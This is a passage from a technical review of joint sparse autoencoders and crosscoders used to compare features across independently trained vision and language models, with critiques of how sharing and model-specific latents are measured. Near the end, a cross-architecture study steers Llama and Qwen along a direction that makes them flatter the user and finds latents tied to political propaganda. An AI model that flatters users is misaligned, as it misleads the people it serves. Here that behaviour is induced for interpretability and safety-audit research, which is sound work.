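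The loss may also favour shared latents. Each code can have only a few active latents, and its error is summed over three models. A latent that reduces the error by 1 in each model reduces the total by 3, while one that reduces it by 2 in DINOv2 and does nothing for the others reduces the total by 2. The code therefore uses the shared latent, even though the other would reduce DINOv2's error twice as much. Because the activations are standardised, the largest reductions come from structure that accounts for a lot of variance in all three models.

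Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this selection and contrast it with separate SAEs, which can learn anything that helps reconstruct the one model each is trained on. Because a USAE would tend to leave out features specific to one model, the small number of latents with low firing entropy doesn't show that the models have few such features. For language models, *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) similarly concludes that the standard crosscoder loss overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially.

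### Comparison with separate SAEs

Thasarathan and colleagues tested what joint training changes by training a separate SAE on each model and matching its decoder vectors one-to-one with the USAE's vectors for the same model. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the ViT, 38% of latents matched, compared with 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP. Random vectors with the same mean and variance produced no matches. They conclude that joint training may find latents that separate training misses.

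Joint training may explain the unmatched 62% to 77%, but Fel and colleagues' TopK SAEs on DINOv2 had an average similarity of only 0.54 across random starts. To know whether joint training is the cause, we would need to measure how well a second separately trained SAE matches the first under the same rule.

The 1,000 latents with the most co-fires matched better, with an average similarity of 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for the ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. For DINOv2 at least, separate training also finds most of the common core, which is some evidence that the core isn't just a product of the joint loss. Frequent latents could also be easier to recover, although important latents aren't always. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in several language models the 50 most important latents of TopK SAEs recurred less often than the average latent.

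The USAE also worked on images unlike its training data. On a collection of celebrity faces, the $R^2$ for DINOv2 was 0.75, almost the same as on ImageNet, but it fell to 0.52 for SigLIP and 0.45 for the ViT. A latent for the lower jaws of animals in ImageNet was active on human jaws, and one for checkerboard textures was active on tiles, sudoku puzzles and crosswords.

### Latents for one model, and pictures that activate them

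Latents with low firing entropy may indicate differences between the models. Those active only in DINOv2 often responded to geometry, such as lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted left or right, the top faces of boxes, corners, and the rims of domes. Latents active only in SigLIP often responded to both an object and related writing, such as star shapes and the word "star", or musical instruments and printed notes.

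Both patterns fit the models' training objectives. Matching different crops and filling in hidden patches would reward DINOv2 for representing the layout of a scene, and SigLIP's training captions often repeat words that are visible in the image. But these explanations came after the examples, which are only a selection. An inactive latent in SigLIP's code also doesn't prove that SigLIP lacks the feature, because the sparse autoencoder's encoder for SigLIP may have failed to learn to detect it.

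To see how the models differ on latents they *do* share, Thasarathan and colleagues introduced coordinated activation maximisation. Ordinary activation maximisation starts with an arbitrary image and changes it step by step to make one unit as active as possible. The coordinated version does this once for each model with the same latent $k$:

$$x_\star^{i} = \underset{x}{\arg\max}\ \ z_k^i(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

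Here $z_k^i(x)$ is the latent's activation when model $i$ processes image $x$, and $R$ penalises images that look unnatural. This produces one synthetic picture per model. For latents such as "curves", "crosses" and "keypads", the pictures from all three models showed recognisably the same thing. Simple shapes were larger in DINOv2's pictures, and its "curves" latent responded most to large curves. For a latent labelled "brown grass", some of the pictures also contained birds, so the label, which was based on real photographs, was incomplete.

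Comparing synthetic pictures that activate the same latent in each model is useful for catching latents that only appear to match, such as one that represents dogs in one model and lawns in another. Real photographs often contain both, but a synthetic picture need only contain what activates the latent. Thasarathan and colleagues show selected examples, so we don't know how often the pictures disagreed.

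The universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) covered only the last layer of each model, and its training became sensitive to the choice of settings when more models were added.

### SPARC: the same active latents in every model

A USAE only encourages the encoders to use the same latents, whereas *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) requires them to. The paper calls each source of activations a stream, and its main experiment has three: DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder, which processes the image's caption. Each stream provides one vector per image instead of one per patch. This avoids having to align patches, but it means the latents describe whole images.

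Each encoder first gives every latent a score. An ordinary TopK SAE would choose the highest scores in each stream separately. SPARC adds up the scores across streams and chooses the $k$ latents with the highest totals:

$$h^s = W_{\text{enc}}^s(x^s - b_{\text{pre}}^s) + b_{\text{enc}}^s, \qquad \mathcal{I} = \text{indices of the } k \text{ largest entries of } \sum_s h^s$$

Each stream then keeps its own scores for the latents in $\mathcal{I}$, sets any negative ones to zero, and drops its other scores. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues call this Global TopK and use $k = 64$ with 8,192 latents.

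Suppose two streams share two latents, only one of which may be active. The latents score 5 and 2 in DINOv2, and −2 and 3 in CLIP. Selecting separately for each model would activate the first latent in DINOv2 and the second in CLIP. The summed scores are 3 and 5, so both streams use the second. The first latent is dropped despite having the highest score in either stream, so this rule also disadvantages latents that matter for only one model.

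The loss then asks every stream's code to reconstruct every stream's activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_s E\big(x^s, \hat{x}^{s \to s}\big) + \lambda \sum_{s \neq t} E\big(x^t, \hat{x}^{s \to t}\big)$$

where $\hat{x}^{s \to t}$ is stream $t$'s activation vector reconstructed from stream $s$'s code and $E$ is the normalised squared error. The number of reconstructions grows with the square of the number of streams, but with stored activations this is affordable. Training took under 25 minutes for three streams and about two hours for ten.

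To test whether a latent has the same meaning in two streams, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 test images that activated it most in each stream and counted their labels. If $n_\ell^s$ is the count of label $\ell$ in stream $s$, the generalised Jaccard similarity of streams $s$ and $t$ is

$$J_{st} = \frac{\sum_\ell \min(n_\ell^s,\ n_\ell^t)}{\sum_\ell \max(n_\ell^s,\ n_\ell^t)}$$

If one stream's images have 40 dog labels and 10 cat labels, and the other's have 30 and 20, the similarity is 40/60, or 0.67. The study also counted how many latents were ever active in each stream.

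| Method | Extra loss between streams | Average Jaccard similarity | Latents active in all three streams | Latents active in one or two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USAE | Its own | 0.22 | 45% | 51% |
| Separate TopK | No | 0.17 | 86% | 14% |
| Separate TopK | Yes | 0.26 | 44% | 56% |
| Global TopK | No | 0.73 | 98% | 0.2% |
| Global TopK (SPARC) | Yes | 0.80 | 84% | 0% |

The large increase from about 0.2 to 0.80 comes mostly from the selection rule. Under Global TopK, a latent can be active on an image only if the combined scores selected it there, so the top 50 images in every stream come from the same pool. Even without the loss between streams, the similarity was 0.73. The score therefore shows that the rule works as intended, but it is weaker evidence about whether DINOv2 and CLIP would use the same latents if each selected its own. Researchers could test that by training with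 Global TopK and then computing each stream's code from its own scores alone.

The same problem affects reconstruction between streams, where SPARC averaged an $R^2$ of 0.51 and the USAE 0.29. SPARC's code for DINOv2 also depends on CLIP, whose scores helped choose the active latents. Choosing 64 of 8,192 latents can encode more than 500 bits, so the code could contain information about CLIP's activations.

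The USAE in this comparison also reconstructed DINOv2 much less accurately than the original, with an $R^2$ of 0.11 compared with 0.77 in Thasarathan and colleagues' experiment. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used the official code, but with whole-image vectors, a lower learning rate and a text stream. The low score may be due more to these settings than to the method.

Forcing the streams together made SPARC worse than separate TopK at reconstructing each CLIP encoder's features from its own code. The $R^2$ fell from 0.73 to 0.66 for the image encoder and from 0.87 to 0.73 for the text encoder, although it rose from 0.07 to 0.69 for DINOv2. Individual SPARC latents were also slightly worse than those of separate TopK at predicting image labels, especially for the text encoder.

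Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also tested three vision models without CLIP, which bears most directly on whether independently trained vision models share features. Reconstruction between DINOv2 and a supervised ViT reached an $R^2$ of 0.53 in one direction and 0.56 in the other. The method failed on the third model, Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image. Swin's $R^2$ was −1.57 even from its own code, far worse than predicting the average vector. When they trained on five image encoders, including these three, Swin reached 0.58 and all scores between models were from 0.47 to 0.63. The earlier failure was therefore probably due to that training run, not to a lack of shared features between Swin and the other models.

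### GB-SAE: one dictionary for all the models

USAE and SPARC share latents but not decoder vectors, as each model keeps its own dictionary. Zhu and Luo argue that the latents then have a common index while the concepts still belong to separate models. Their gated bottleneck sparse autoencoder (GB-SAE) has one dictionary that all the models use, plus a private dictionary for each. For ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, it processes a patch vector in four steps:

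1. A fixed random matrix maps the vector to 768 numbers. Each model has its own matrix, with perpendicular rows or columns, so for a model of width 768 it is just a random rotation.
2. A single encoder, the same for all models, scores 6,144 latents and keeps the 32 highest.
3. A gate splits each latent's activation into a shared and a private part. Latent $k$ has a learned number $g_k$ between 0 and 1, which is the same for every model and every image.
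4. The shared dictionary decodes the shared parts, the model's private dictionary decodes the private parts, and the sum is the reconstruction.

In symbols, with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry,

$$\hat{x}^i = D^{\text{sh}}(g \odot z^i) + D_i^{\text{pr}}\big((1-g) \odot z^i\big)$$

The loss contains the error of the full reconstruction and the error of the shared part alone, so that the private dictionaries don't replace the shared part. A third term penalises differences between the models' shared activations on the same patch, and a fourth pushes each $g_k$ towards 0 or 1.

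The full reconstruction had an average $R^2$ of 0.60. The shared part alone reached 0.54, and the private dictionaries alone reached 0.11. A separate SAE for each model averaged 0.71. Zhu and Luo compare the 0.54, which comes from reconstructing each model's activations from its own code, with scores of 0.20 for USAE and 0.41 for SPARC in their tests. Those two scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.54 because they come from reconstructing one model's activations from another model's code.

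Classifiers trained on the shared reconstructions got 86% of ImageNet labels right, compared with an average of 76% for those trained on the projected activations. But the 86% apparently comes from combining all three backbones, and a classifier trained on the ViT's projected activations alone got 85%, which is unsurprising because the ViT was trained on the same labels.

### Whether one decoder vector can serve three models

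The shared dictionary has to add the same vector for a feature in every model, but the random rotations in step 1 don't make the models' directions for that feature similar. Zhu and Luo say that the projection keeps the geometry within each model and does not align the models with each other. They confirmed this by searching one model's projected activations for the image most similar to an image in another model, which gave results close to chance.

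Some joint dictionaries rely on the shared encoder and the alignment term to align features across models. Suppose the directions for whiskers in the three projected spaces are $u_A$, $u_B$ and $u_C$, each of length one. Random directions in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.03. A single encoder row can still detect all three, for example if it is their sum, so the same latent can be active in every model.

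The decoder vector is harder to share. If the latent has the same activation in every model, the best single vector is the average, $(u_A + u_B + u_C)/3$. It reduces the squared error in each model from 1 to 2/3, so it explains only a third of the feature's variance. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) finds, in the related case of images and text, that using one decoder vector for two different directions raises the reconstruction error.

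The same limit applies to the whole dictionary. If the three models had identical shared codes for every patch, the shared dictionary would produce the same reconstruction for all of them. Because their activations lie in nearly perpendicular directions, the average $R^2$ could then be at most about one third. Zhu and Luo report 0.54, so the shared codes must differ considerably between the models. Adding a fourth backbone, the convolutional network ConvNeXt, lowers the limit to a quarter, but the shared dictionary's average $R^2$ stayed at about 0.54.

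Some latents in the shared part are therefore probably active mainly in one model. An ordinary SAE trained on the pooled activations of three models could reach a good $R^2$ by using about 2,000 latents for each model. It would have one dictionary and one encoder, but no latent would need to represent the same feature in two models.

Zhu and Luo also found that giving more weight to the shared reconstruction made searches across models much less accurate, while giving more weight to alignment made reconstruction worse. We would expect this trade-off if a decoder vector can't fit all the models at once. With four backbones and 5,000 images, searches using the shared reconstructions ranked the same image in another model first only 3% of the time, compared with 0.02% by chance. The shared part therefore contains some real alignment, but $R^2$ doesn't measure how much.

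Simple changes to the design could avoid the conflict. Each model could have its own decoder vector for a shared latent, as in a crosscoder, or the projections could be learned. Zhu and Luo's data suggest that learned projections would help, because after adding a trained linear layer to the projected activations, they could find the same image in another model 96% of the time.

### Which mean the $R^2$ uses

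Zhu and Luo measure $R^2$ against the mean of all the representations under test, which could mean one model's activations or all three models' together. The difference matters because GB-SAE, unlike a USAE, doesn't standardise the activations first.

Suppose the three models' average vectors are perpendicular after projection and have length 1, and each model's activations vary around its average with a variance of 1. The squared distance from each model's average to the joint average is 2/3, so always predicting the joint average gives an error of 5/3. A dictionary that always returned the average of the model a vector came from would have an error of 1. Its $R^2$ would be 0.4, although it would have captured nothing about any image. If $R^2$ were measured against each model's own average instead, it would be 0.

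Zhu and Luo probably use a separate mean for each model, because they also report scores for the original activations before projection, and vectors of different widths have no joint average. If so, differences between the models' averages don't inflate the 0.54. The limit of one third for identical codes holds with either mean, so neither choice supports the claim that one set of decoder vectors serves all the models.

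### Adding a model the dictionary has never seen

In their final test, Zhu and Luo applied the shared dictionary to CLIP, which they had left out of training. They froze the encoder, the gate and the shared dictionary, replaced the random projection with a linear adapter trained for CLIP, and trained a private dictionary. The shared part reached an $R^2$ of 0.48 or 0.50, depending on its weight in the loss, and the total with the private dictionary was 0.83.

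This test differs from the main experiment because the adapter can rotate CLIP's directions towards those in the shared dictionary, which the random projections could not do for the other models. Success would show that a linear map can turn CLIP's activations into vectors the dictionary can reconstruct, much as successful model stitching shows that one network can use another's output.

The adapter can also make the task easier. GB-SAE reconstructs the projected vector, and the projection is trained here, so the adapter could learn to discard whatever the dictionary can't express, leaving a simpler vector to reconstruct. The total for CLIP was suspiciously high, above that of any model in the original training set and above the 0.71 of separate SAEs. The discarded information would count as error if Zhu and Luo mapped the reconstruction back to CLIP's original space before scoring it, but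 they don't specify this for CLIP.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. It trains adapters that map several models into a common space, and a single SAE on four of those models. The SAE left 10.6% of the variance unexplained for OLMo, which it wasn't trained on, compared with 13.2% to 14.5% for the four models it was trained on. These percentages are also measured in the common space, so they don't include anything the adapters removed.

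Zhu and Luo could check how much of the CLIP result depends on a shared dictionary by fitting the same kind of adapter to an SAE trained on DINOv2 alone and scoring both dictionaries in CLIP's original space. If they did equally well, the result would reflect what a linear adapter can do rather than what the three training models have in common.

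## Crosscoders on independently trained networks, and false differences

A joint dictionary such as USAE or GB-SAE can make vision models look more alike than they are. Crosscoders can also cause the opposite error, in which a latent seems to belong to one model although both models represent the feature. The evidence on this error comes from language models. Researchers first compared models with their fine-tuned copies, and later with independently trained networks.

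### A feature that the penalty hides

As the earlier crosscoder example showed, an L1 penalty can make a crosscoder miss a feature in a model that represents it weakly. If a latent contributes $c$ to the reconstruction of a true signal $a$ in one model, that model's term in the loss is $(a - c)^2 + \lambda c$, so the best contribution is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Suppose two models both represent whiskers, with a signal of 1.0 in model A and 0.3 in model B. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the latent contributes 0.6 to model A's reconstruction and nothing to model B's. Its relative decoder norm then marks it as specific to A, even though B also represents whiskers.

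Every signal weaker than 0.4 disappears this way, and the ratios between stronger signals change. If whiskers had a signal of 0.45 in B, the contribution would be 0.05, and B's share of the decoder length would be 8% instead of 31%. The label also depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and the original signals, the contributions would be 0.8 and 0.1, so B's share would be 11% and the latent would no longer count as specific to A under a 5% cutoff.

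### Shrinkage and decoupling

Minder and colleagues call this problem complete shrinkage. They also describe a second one, latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder does reconstruct the feature in both models but uses different latents for each. Take a shared latent with activation $z$ and decoder vectors $w^A$ and $w^B$. We could replace it with two latents that have the same activation, one with only the vector $w^A$ and the other with only $w^B$. The reconstructions stay the same, and so does the penalty:

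$$z\big(\|w^A\| + \|w^B\|\big) = z\big(\|w^A\| + 0\big) + z\big(0 + \|w^B\|\big)$$

The L1 loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent. Splitting the feature can even use fewer latents. Suppose both models use the feature on some inputs, but each also uses it on some inputs where the other doesn't. An accurate dictionary would need three latents, one for the common inputs and one for each model's additional inputs. Two latents, one per model, achieve the same loss and free the third for something else. Both would look model-specific, although the models share the feature on many inputs.

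To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. They take a latent that seems specific to a chat model and measure how much of it they can find in the base model:

$$\beta_i^m = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min}\ \sum_n \big\|\beta\, z_i(n)\, w_i^{\text{chat}} - y^m(n)\big\|_2^2, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{\text{base}}}{\beta_i^{\text{chat}}}$$

Here $n$ runs over the tokens, and $y^m$ is a set of vectors from model $m$. A ratio $\nu_i$ near 0 means that the latent is absent from the base model, while a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Minder and colleagues compute the ratio twice, with different vectors for $y^m$:

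- For shrinkage, they use the part of each model's activation that the *other* latents fail to reconstruct. In the whiskers example, this part contains whiskers at 1.0 in one model and 0.3 in the other, so the ratio is 0.3.
- For decoupling, they use the crosscoder's reconstruction. A high ratio means that other latents already reconstruct the feature in the base model.

They accept a latent as specific to the chat model if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5, so the whiskers latent would be rejected.

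### What changed with BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues applied the test to crosscoders for five pairs of models, each a model and a fine-tuned version of it. For every pair, they trained one crosscoder with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalise decoder length. The table shows how many latents seemed specific to the fine-tuned model and how many of those were false, meaning they had a ratio above 0.6.

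| Fine-tuned model | L1: specific | L1: false | BatchTopK: specific | BatchTopK: false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

With an L1 penalty, 49.5% of the apparent differences were false for Llama 3.1 8B, and at least half were false for every other pair. The BatchTopK figures for the last two pairs mean little, because no latents passed the cutoff. Minder and colleagues also examined the 3,176 latents in each Gemma chat crosscoder that leaned most towards the chat model. Both ratios were below 0.2 for 301 of the BatchTopK latents, compared with 13 of the L1 latents, so BatchTopK's low error rate was not just a result of finding fewer differences.

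The reasons follow from the loss. Without a penalty on length, the whiskers latent contributes 1.0 to model A and 0.3 to model B, as it should. Minder and colleagues' measure of specificity is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|w^A\| - \|w^B\|}{\max(\|w^A\|, \|w^B\|)}\right)$$

which is 0.85 here, below their cutoff of 0.9. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a split feature uses up two active latents where a shared one would use one.

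Minder and colleagues also checked whether the labels matter for behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's. For the first nine tokens scored in each answer, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap, and the half with the lowest closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest $\Delta$ did no better than the other half. However, over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all their latents together. Even a crosscoder with reliable labels can therefore miss much of the difference between two models.

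BatchTopK is also biased towards latents that help several models, as the USAE loss is. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by selecting latents for each model separately, but most of the additional chat-specific latents were products of decoupling.

Some of the apparent decoupling may also reflect real differences. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-specific latent and a base-specific latent had nearly the same decoder vector. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, which means that both models have the feature but use it in different situations.

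Latent scaling doesn't work on independently trained networks, because it searches for one model's decoder vector in the other model's activations, and the axes of the two models don't correspond. A version for such networks would have to fit the direction as well. With the activations of model B centred, the best direction for latent $i$ is

$$v_i = \frac{\sum_n z_i(n)\, x^B(n)}{\sum_n z_i(n)^2}$$

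We could then compare the variance that $z_i v_i$ explains with the variance it explains after shuffling the inputs. This would detect whiskers in B whichever direction B uses to represent them. But it would also detect anything that tends to occur with whiskers, so a positive result would be weaker evidence than in a fine-tuned copy.

### Latents reserved for what the models share

Even a latent that truly helps only one model can be hard to interpret, because it competes with shared latents for limited space and often combines unrelated features. To reduce this competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved a set $S$ of latents for shared features, as described earlier, and left the others, $F$, free:

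$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \|x^m - \hat{x}^m\|_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} z_i \|w_i\|_2 + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} z_i \sum_m \|w_i^m\|_2$$

Each reserved latent has a single decoder vector $w_i$ and a lower penalty, $\lambda_S$. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude model with its fine-tuned version this way, most of the model-specific latents had one clear meaning and related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

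The reserved latents can also prevent some shrinkage. Suppose a reserved latent represents whiskers with $\lambda_S = 0.08$, and both models use the same direction. Its best contribution to each model is 0.63, for a total loss of about 0.30. The free latent from the first example, with contributions of 0.6 and 0, has a loss of 0.73. The crosscoder would therefore use the reserved latent, and whiskers would correctly count as shared. But the dictionary would also wrongly represent whiskers as equally strong in both models.

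Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention an alternative in which a reserved latent's decoder vectors have the same length in both models but can point in different directions. This would suit independently trained networks better.

### A dense model and a mixture of experts

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* applies these methods to two small language models trained separately from scratch. One is a dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token. The other is a mixture of experts (MoE), in which each layer has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Both models have five layers, use the same number of weights per token, and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's stories, so they differ mainly in architecture.

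The study first trained a standard crosscoder on the third layer of both models. Many latents counted as shared because their decoder vectors had similar lengths in the two models, but the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The study concludes that the standard objective overestimates how much the models share.

That conclusion may be correct, since joint training favours shared latents, but the perpendicular vectors are poor evidence for it. The two models have unrelated axes, so even their decoder vectors for the *same* feature should be nearly perpendicular. A better test would check whether the latent's activations fit each model separately, or whether each model's activations alone can predict when the latent fires.

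The study then reserved some latents for shared features and gave each a single decoder vector for both models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 between the penalties led to poor reconstructions and too many active latents. A ratio of about 0.7 worked better. The study suggests that independently trained models need stronger regularisation because their activations differ more. Another possible reason is that a single decoder vector can't fit models with unrelated axes, as with GB-SAE.

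The crosscoder, which also used BatchTopK, explained about 87% of the variance. The study counted 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the MoE. Unlike in comparisons with a fine-tuned copy, the decoder lengths did not form three clear clusters, so the counts depend heavily on where the boundaries are set. The study sets them at 0.3 and 0.7 on Minder and colleagues' measure, $\Delta$. A latent with a $\Delta$ of 0.7 has a decoder vector 60% as long in one model as in the other, so a "dense-only" latent can still contribute substantially to the MoE.

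The study doesn't mention rescaling the two models' activations, so a difference in scale could also explain the larger number for the dense model. The MoE-specific latents fired more often than the shared ones, and the dense-specific latents less often. The study presents this as a sign that the MoE has more specialised representations, but it did not examine what any of the latents respond to.

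### Separate partitions for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares much larger language models with different architectures. It introduces the dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), which divides the latents into three groups before training. One group reads and reconstructs only model A's activations, another only model B's, and the third both. Latents in A's group receive no training signal from B's reconstruction error, so they are under no pressure to become shared.

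Jiralerspong and Bricken mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba. Their DFC had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model. Because the models split text differently, the researchers first had to align the tokens. If one model had a single token for "1989" and the other had "198" and "9", they extended the shorter piece until the texts matched, then used the activation at each model's last token in the matched text.

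An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder did not cleanly separate these models' features either. Even among the 500 latents most specific to Llama, Llama's share of the decoder length averaged 0.89, so these latents still had a noticeable decoder vector for Qwen. A DFC sets this vector to exactly zero by design, so the zero doesn't prove that the other model lacks the feature. The researcher also chooses the number of model-specific latents, so 5% of the latents would belong to each model even if the models had no differences.

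Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 known features, of which 51 were specific to each model. They passed the second model's features through a random linear map and a shift, so the axes of the two models did not correspond. The DFC recovered more of the model-specific features than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when there were fewer latents than features. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared features placed in a model-specific group. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for safety audits, because researchers can later check any suspicious latent that the method finds, but not those it misses. However, false differences are as harmful as missed ones when the goal is to estimate how much two networks share.

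For the real models, they used two further controls. The first tested whether the shared latents connect the models correctly. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, found the shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to it, and combined those latents' Qwen vectors into a new direction. Adding this direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way. The original direction was not in the dictionary (its highest cosine similarity with any decoder vector was 0.38), so this is good evidence that the shared latents link related directions in the two models.

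The second control tests the model-specific latents without relying on the crosscoder's labels. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, as in model stitching, and used it to translate a latent's decoder vector. They steered each model with its version of the vector, and a language model rated the effects from 1 (the same) to 5 (entirely different). Model-specific latents from the DFC scored 5 more often than those from a standard crosscoder, while the shared latents of the two designs had almost identical scores.

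A score of 5 can also mean that the linear map failed. The map minimises the total squared error, so it may translate a rare or weak feature badly even if both models have it. The test also covers only latents that people can interpret and that have a clear effect when steered.

Most of the DFC's model-specific latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The most notable ones did:

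- A latent specific to Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Steering it one way produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and steering it the other way produced a more truthful answer.
- A latent specific to Llama made it assert American superiority.
- In a second comparison, a latent specific to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B controlled whether the model refused requests because of copyright.

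Earlier work led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political latents, but they did not expect the copyright latent, so the method can reveal differences that researchers aren't looking for. They also found a Communist Party latent in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the other model in the second comparison. DeepSeek built that model on a Qwen3 base model, so this finding is not fully independent.

The results also varied between training runs. The broad Communist Party latent appeared in all five DFCs trained on Llama and Qwen, even though the DFCs differed in random seed or in the size of the model-specific groups. The American latent appeared in four, and narrower latents about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans appeared in two or three. The absence of a latent from one run is therefore weak evidence about the model.

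Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representations. They claim that Qwen has a direction for following the Communist Party's positions that has no linear counterpart in Llama, although Llama surely has information about those positions. Similarly, DINOv2 might lack a direction for Brazil but still represent beaches, flags and pavement patterns from which another network could infer the country.

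### Letting each model choose its own latents

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) asked how to tell whether a joint dictionary is really shared. They trained one on four language models with one to two billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder for the same 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active per token.

SharedSAE usually selects the active latents by adding up the models' scores, as SPARC does, but it first divides each model's scores by their overall size. Without this step, Gemma had 93% of the influence on the selection, because its activations are far larger than those of some other models. In half of the training steps, the scores of one randomly selected model determine the active latents for all the models. The loss also trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations,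 as in a USAE.

After training, Ognev and colleagues selected latents separately for each model and measured whether the selections still agreed. This removes the agreement that a shared selection creates automatically. The table shows the median correlation between a latent's activations in two models, and how many of its 50 strongest tokens are the same in both. The last column uses an equal number of frequently used latents from each method.

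| Dictionary | Correlation, joint choice | Correlation, separate choice | Same tokens among the top 50, separate choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 | 33 |
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 | 19 |
| USAE | not applicable | 0.00 | 28 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | not applicable | 0.43 | 13 |

SPARC scored highest when it selected latents jointly across the models, and lost nearly all of its agreement when it selected them separately for each model. Its high score therefore came largely from the selection rule, at least on these models, whose activations differ in scale far more than SPARC's design allows for. USAE's agreement was high on frequent latents and low on the rest, which resembles the small core of shared features that Thasarathan and colleagues found in vision models. SharedSAE scored 0.79, about the same as the 0.77 for the best matches between two SAEs trained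 on *one* of these models from different random initializations.

When the four models each independently selected 128 latents for a token, all four shared 59 of them on average, compared with about 3 by chance. Measuring how evenly the models use each latent was nearly useless, because randomly reassigned latents with similar frequencies scored 3.65 out of a possible 4, close to SharedSAE's 3.88.

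Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that the training explains some of this agreement, because it rewards the models for making similar choices with similar strengths. The agreement is weaker on measures that the training did not directly optimise. They compared the distances between decoder vectors within each model, as Lan and colleagues did, and found a correlation of 0.31 between models, compared with 0.00 after shuffling. Scores for how strongly a latent influences each model's output had a correlation of 0.48. The models appear to have many latents with similar meanings but use them somewhat differently.

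SharedSAE also illustrates how a rare latent can easily look specific to one model because a small sample contains too few examples of it. Ognev and colleagues classified a latent as model-specific if only one model selected it for at least 0.1% of tokens. Of the latents that met this criterion on 20,000 tokens, only 22% still did on 100,000. Another 36% were shared, and the rest fell below the threshold in every model. By contrast, 92% of the latents that all four models shared on the smaller sample remained shared on the larger one.

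### Fitting a new model to a frozen dictionary

Ognev and colleagues then added models that were not used in the original training. They froze the dictionary and the original models' encoders and decoders, and trained only an encoder and a decoder for each new model. In half of the training steps, the original models' encoders determined the latents, and the new decoder reconstructed the new model's activations from them. In the other half, the new encoder determined the latents.

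Training to select latents independently was essential. For Qwen3.5-2B, whose architecture differs from that of the original models, a version with this training explained 78% of the variance when it selected its own latents, which was 97% of what a separate SAE achieved. A version without the training explained 35%.

The new model's latents fired on the same tokens as before, which is stronger evidence that it shares the dictionary than good reconstruction alone. Its new encoder and decoder have as many adjustable weights as a separate SAE, so they could reconstruct well while giving the latents entirely new meanings. Ognev and colleagues left Gemma out of one training run and added it later. Its correlation with the original models was 0.79, the same as when all four trained together. A linear map from Gemma to one of the original models gave a correlation of 0.72.

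This is a stricter test than Zhu and Luo's experiment with CLIP, where a trained adapter could discard whatever the dictionary could not represent. In SharedSAE, the target is the new model's original activation, so discarded information counts as error. Adding a network with random weights would also be useful. Such a network still carries information about which word it was given, so its score would show how much of the agreement comes from the input rather than from what the models learned.

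### What should hold for vision models

The problems with the L1 penalty should apply equally to vision models, because they follow from the loss alone. An L1 crosscoder trained on DINOv2 and SigLIP would drop any signal weaker than $\lambda/2$ from either model. Its loss would also be the same for one shared latent as for two model-specific ones. USAE and SPARC use TopK instead, so they avoid this shrinkage, but they are still biased towards latents that help several models at once.

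Decoupling may be a greater danger for images than for text. Researchers can align tokens by matching the text exactly, which worked for over 99% of Jiralerspong and Bricken's samples. But DINOv2's patches only partly overlap with SigLIP's, so a small object near the edge of a patch may activate the same feature at slightly different positions in the two models. The crosscoder would treat this as a feature that the models use on different inputs, and in that case splitting it into two model-specific latents saves a latent.

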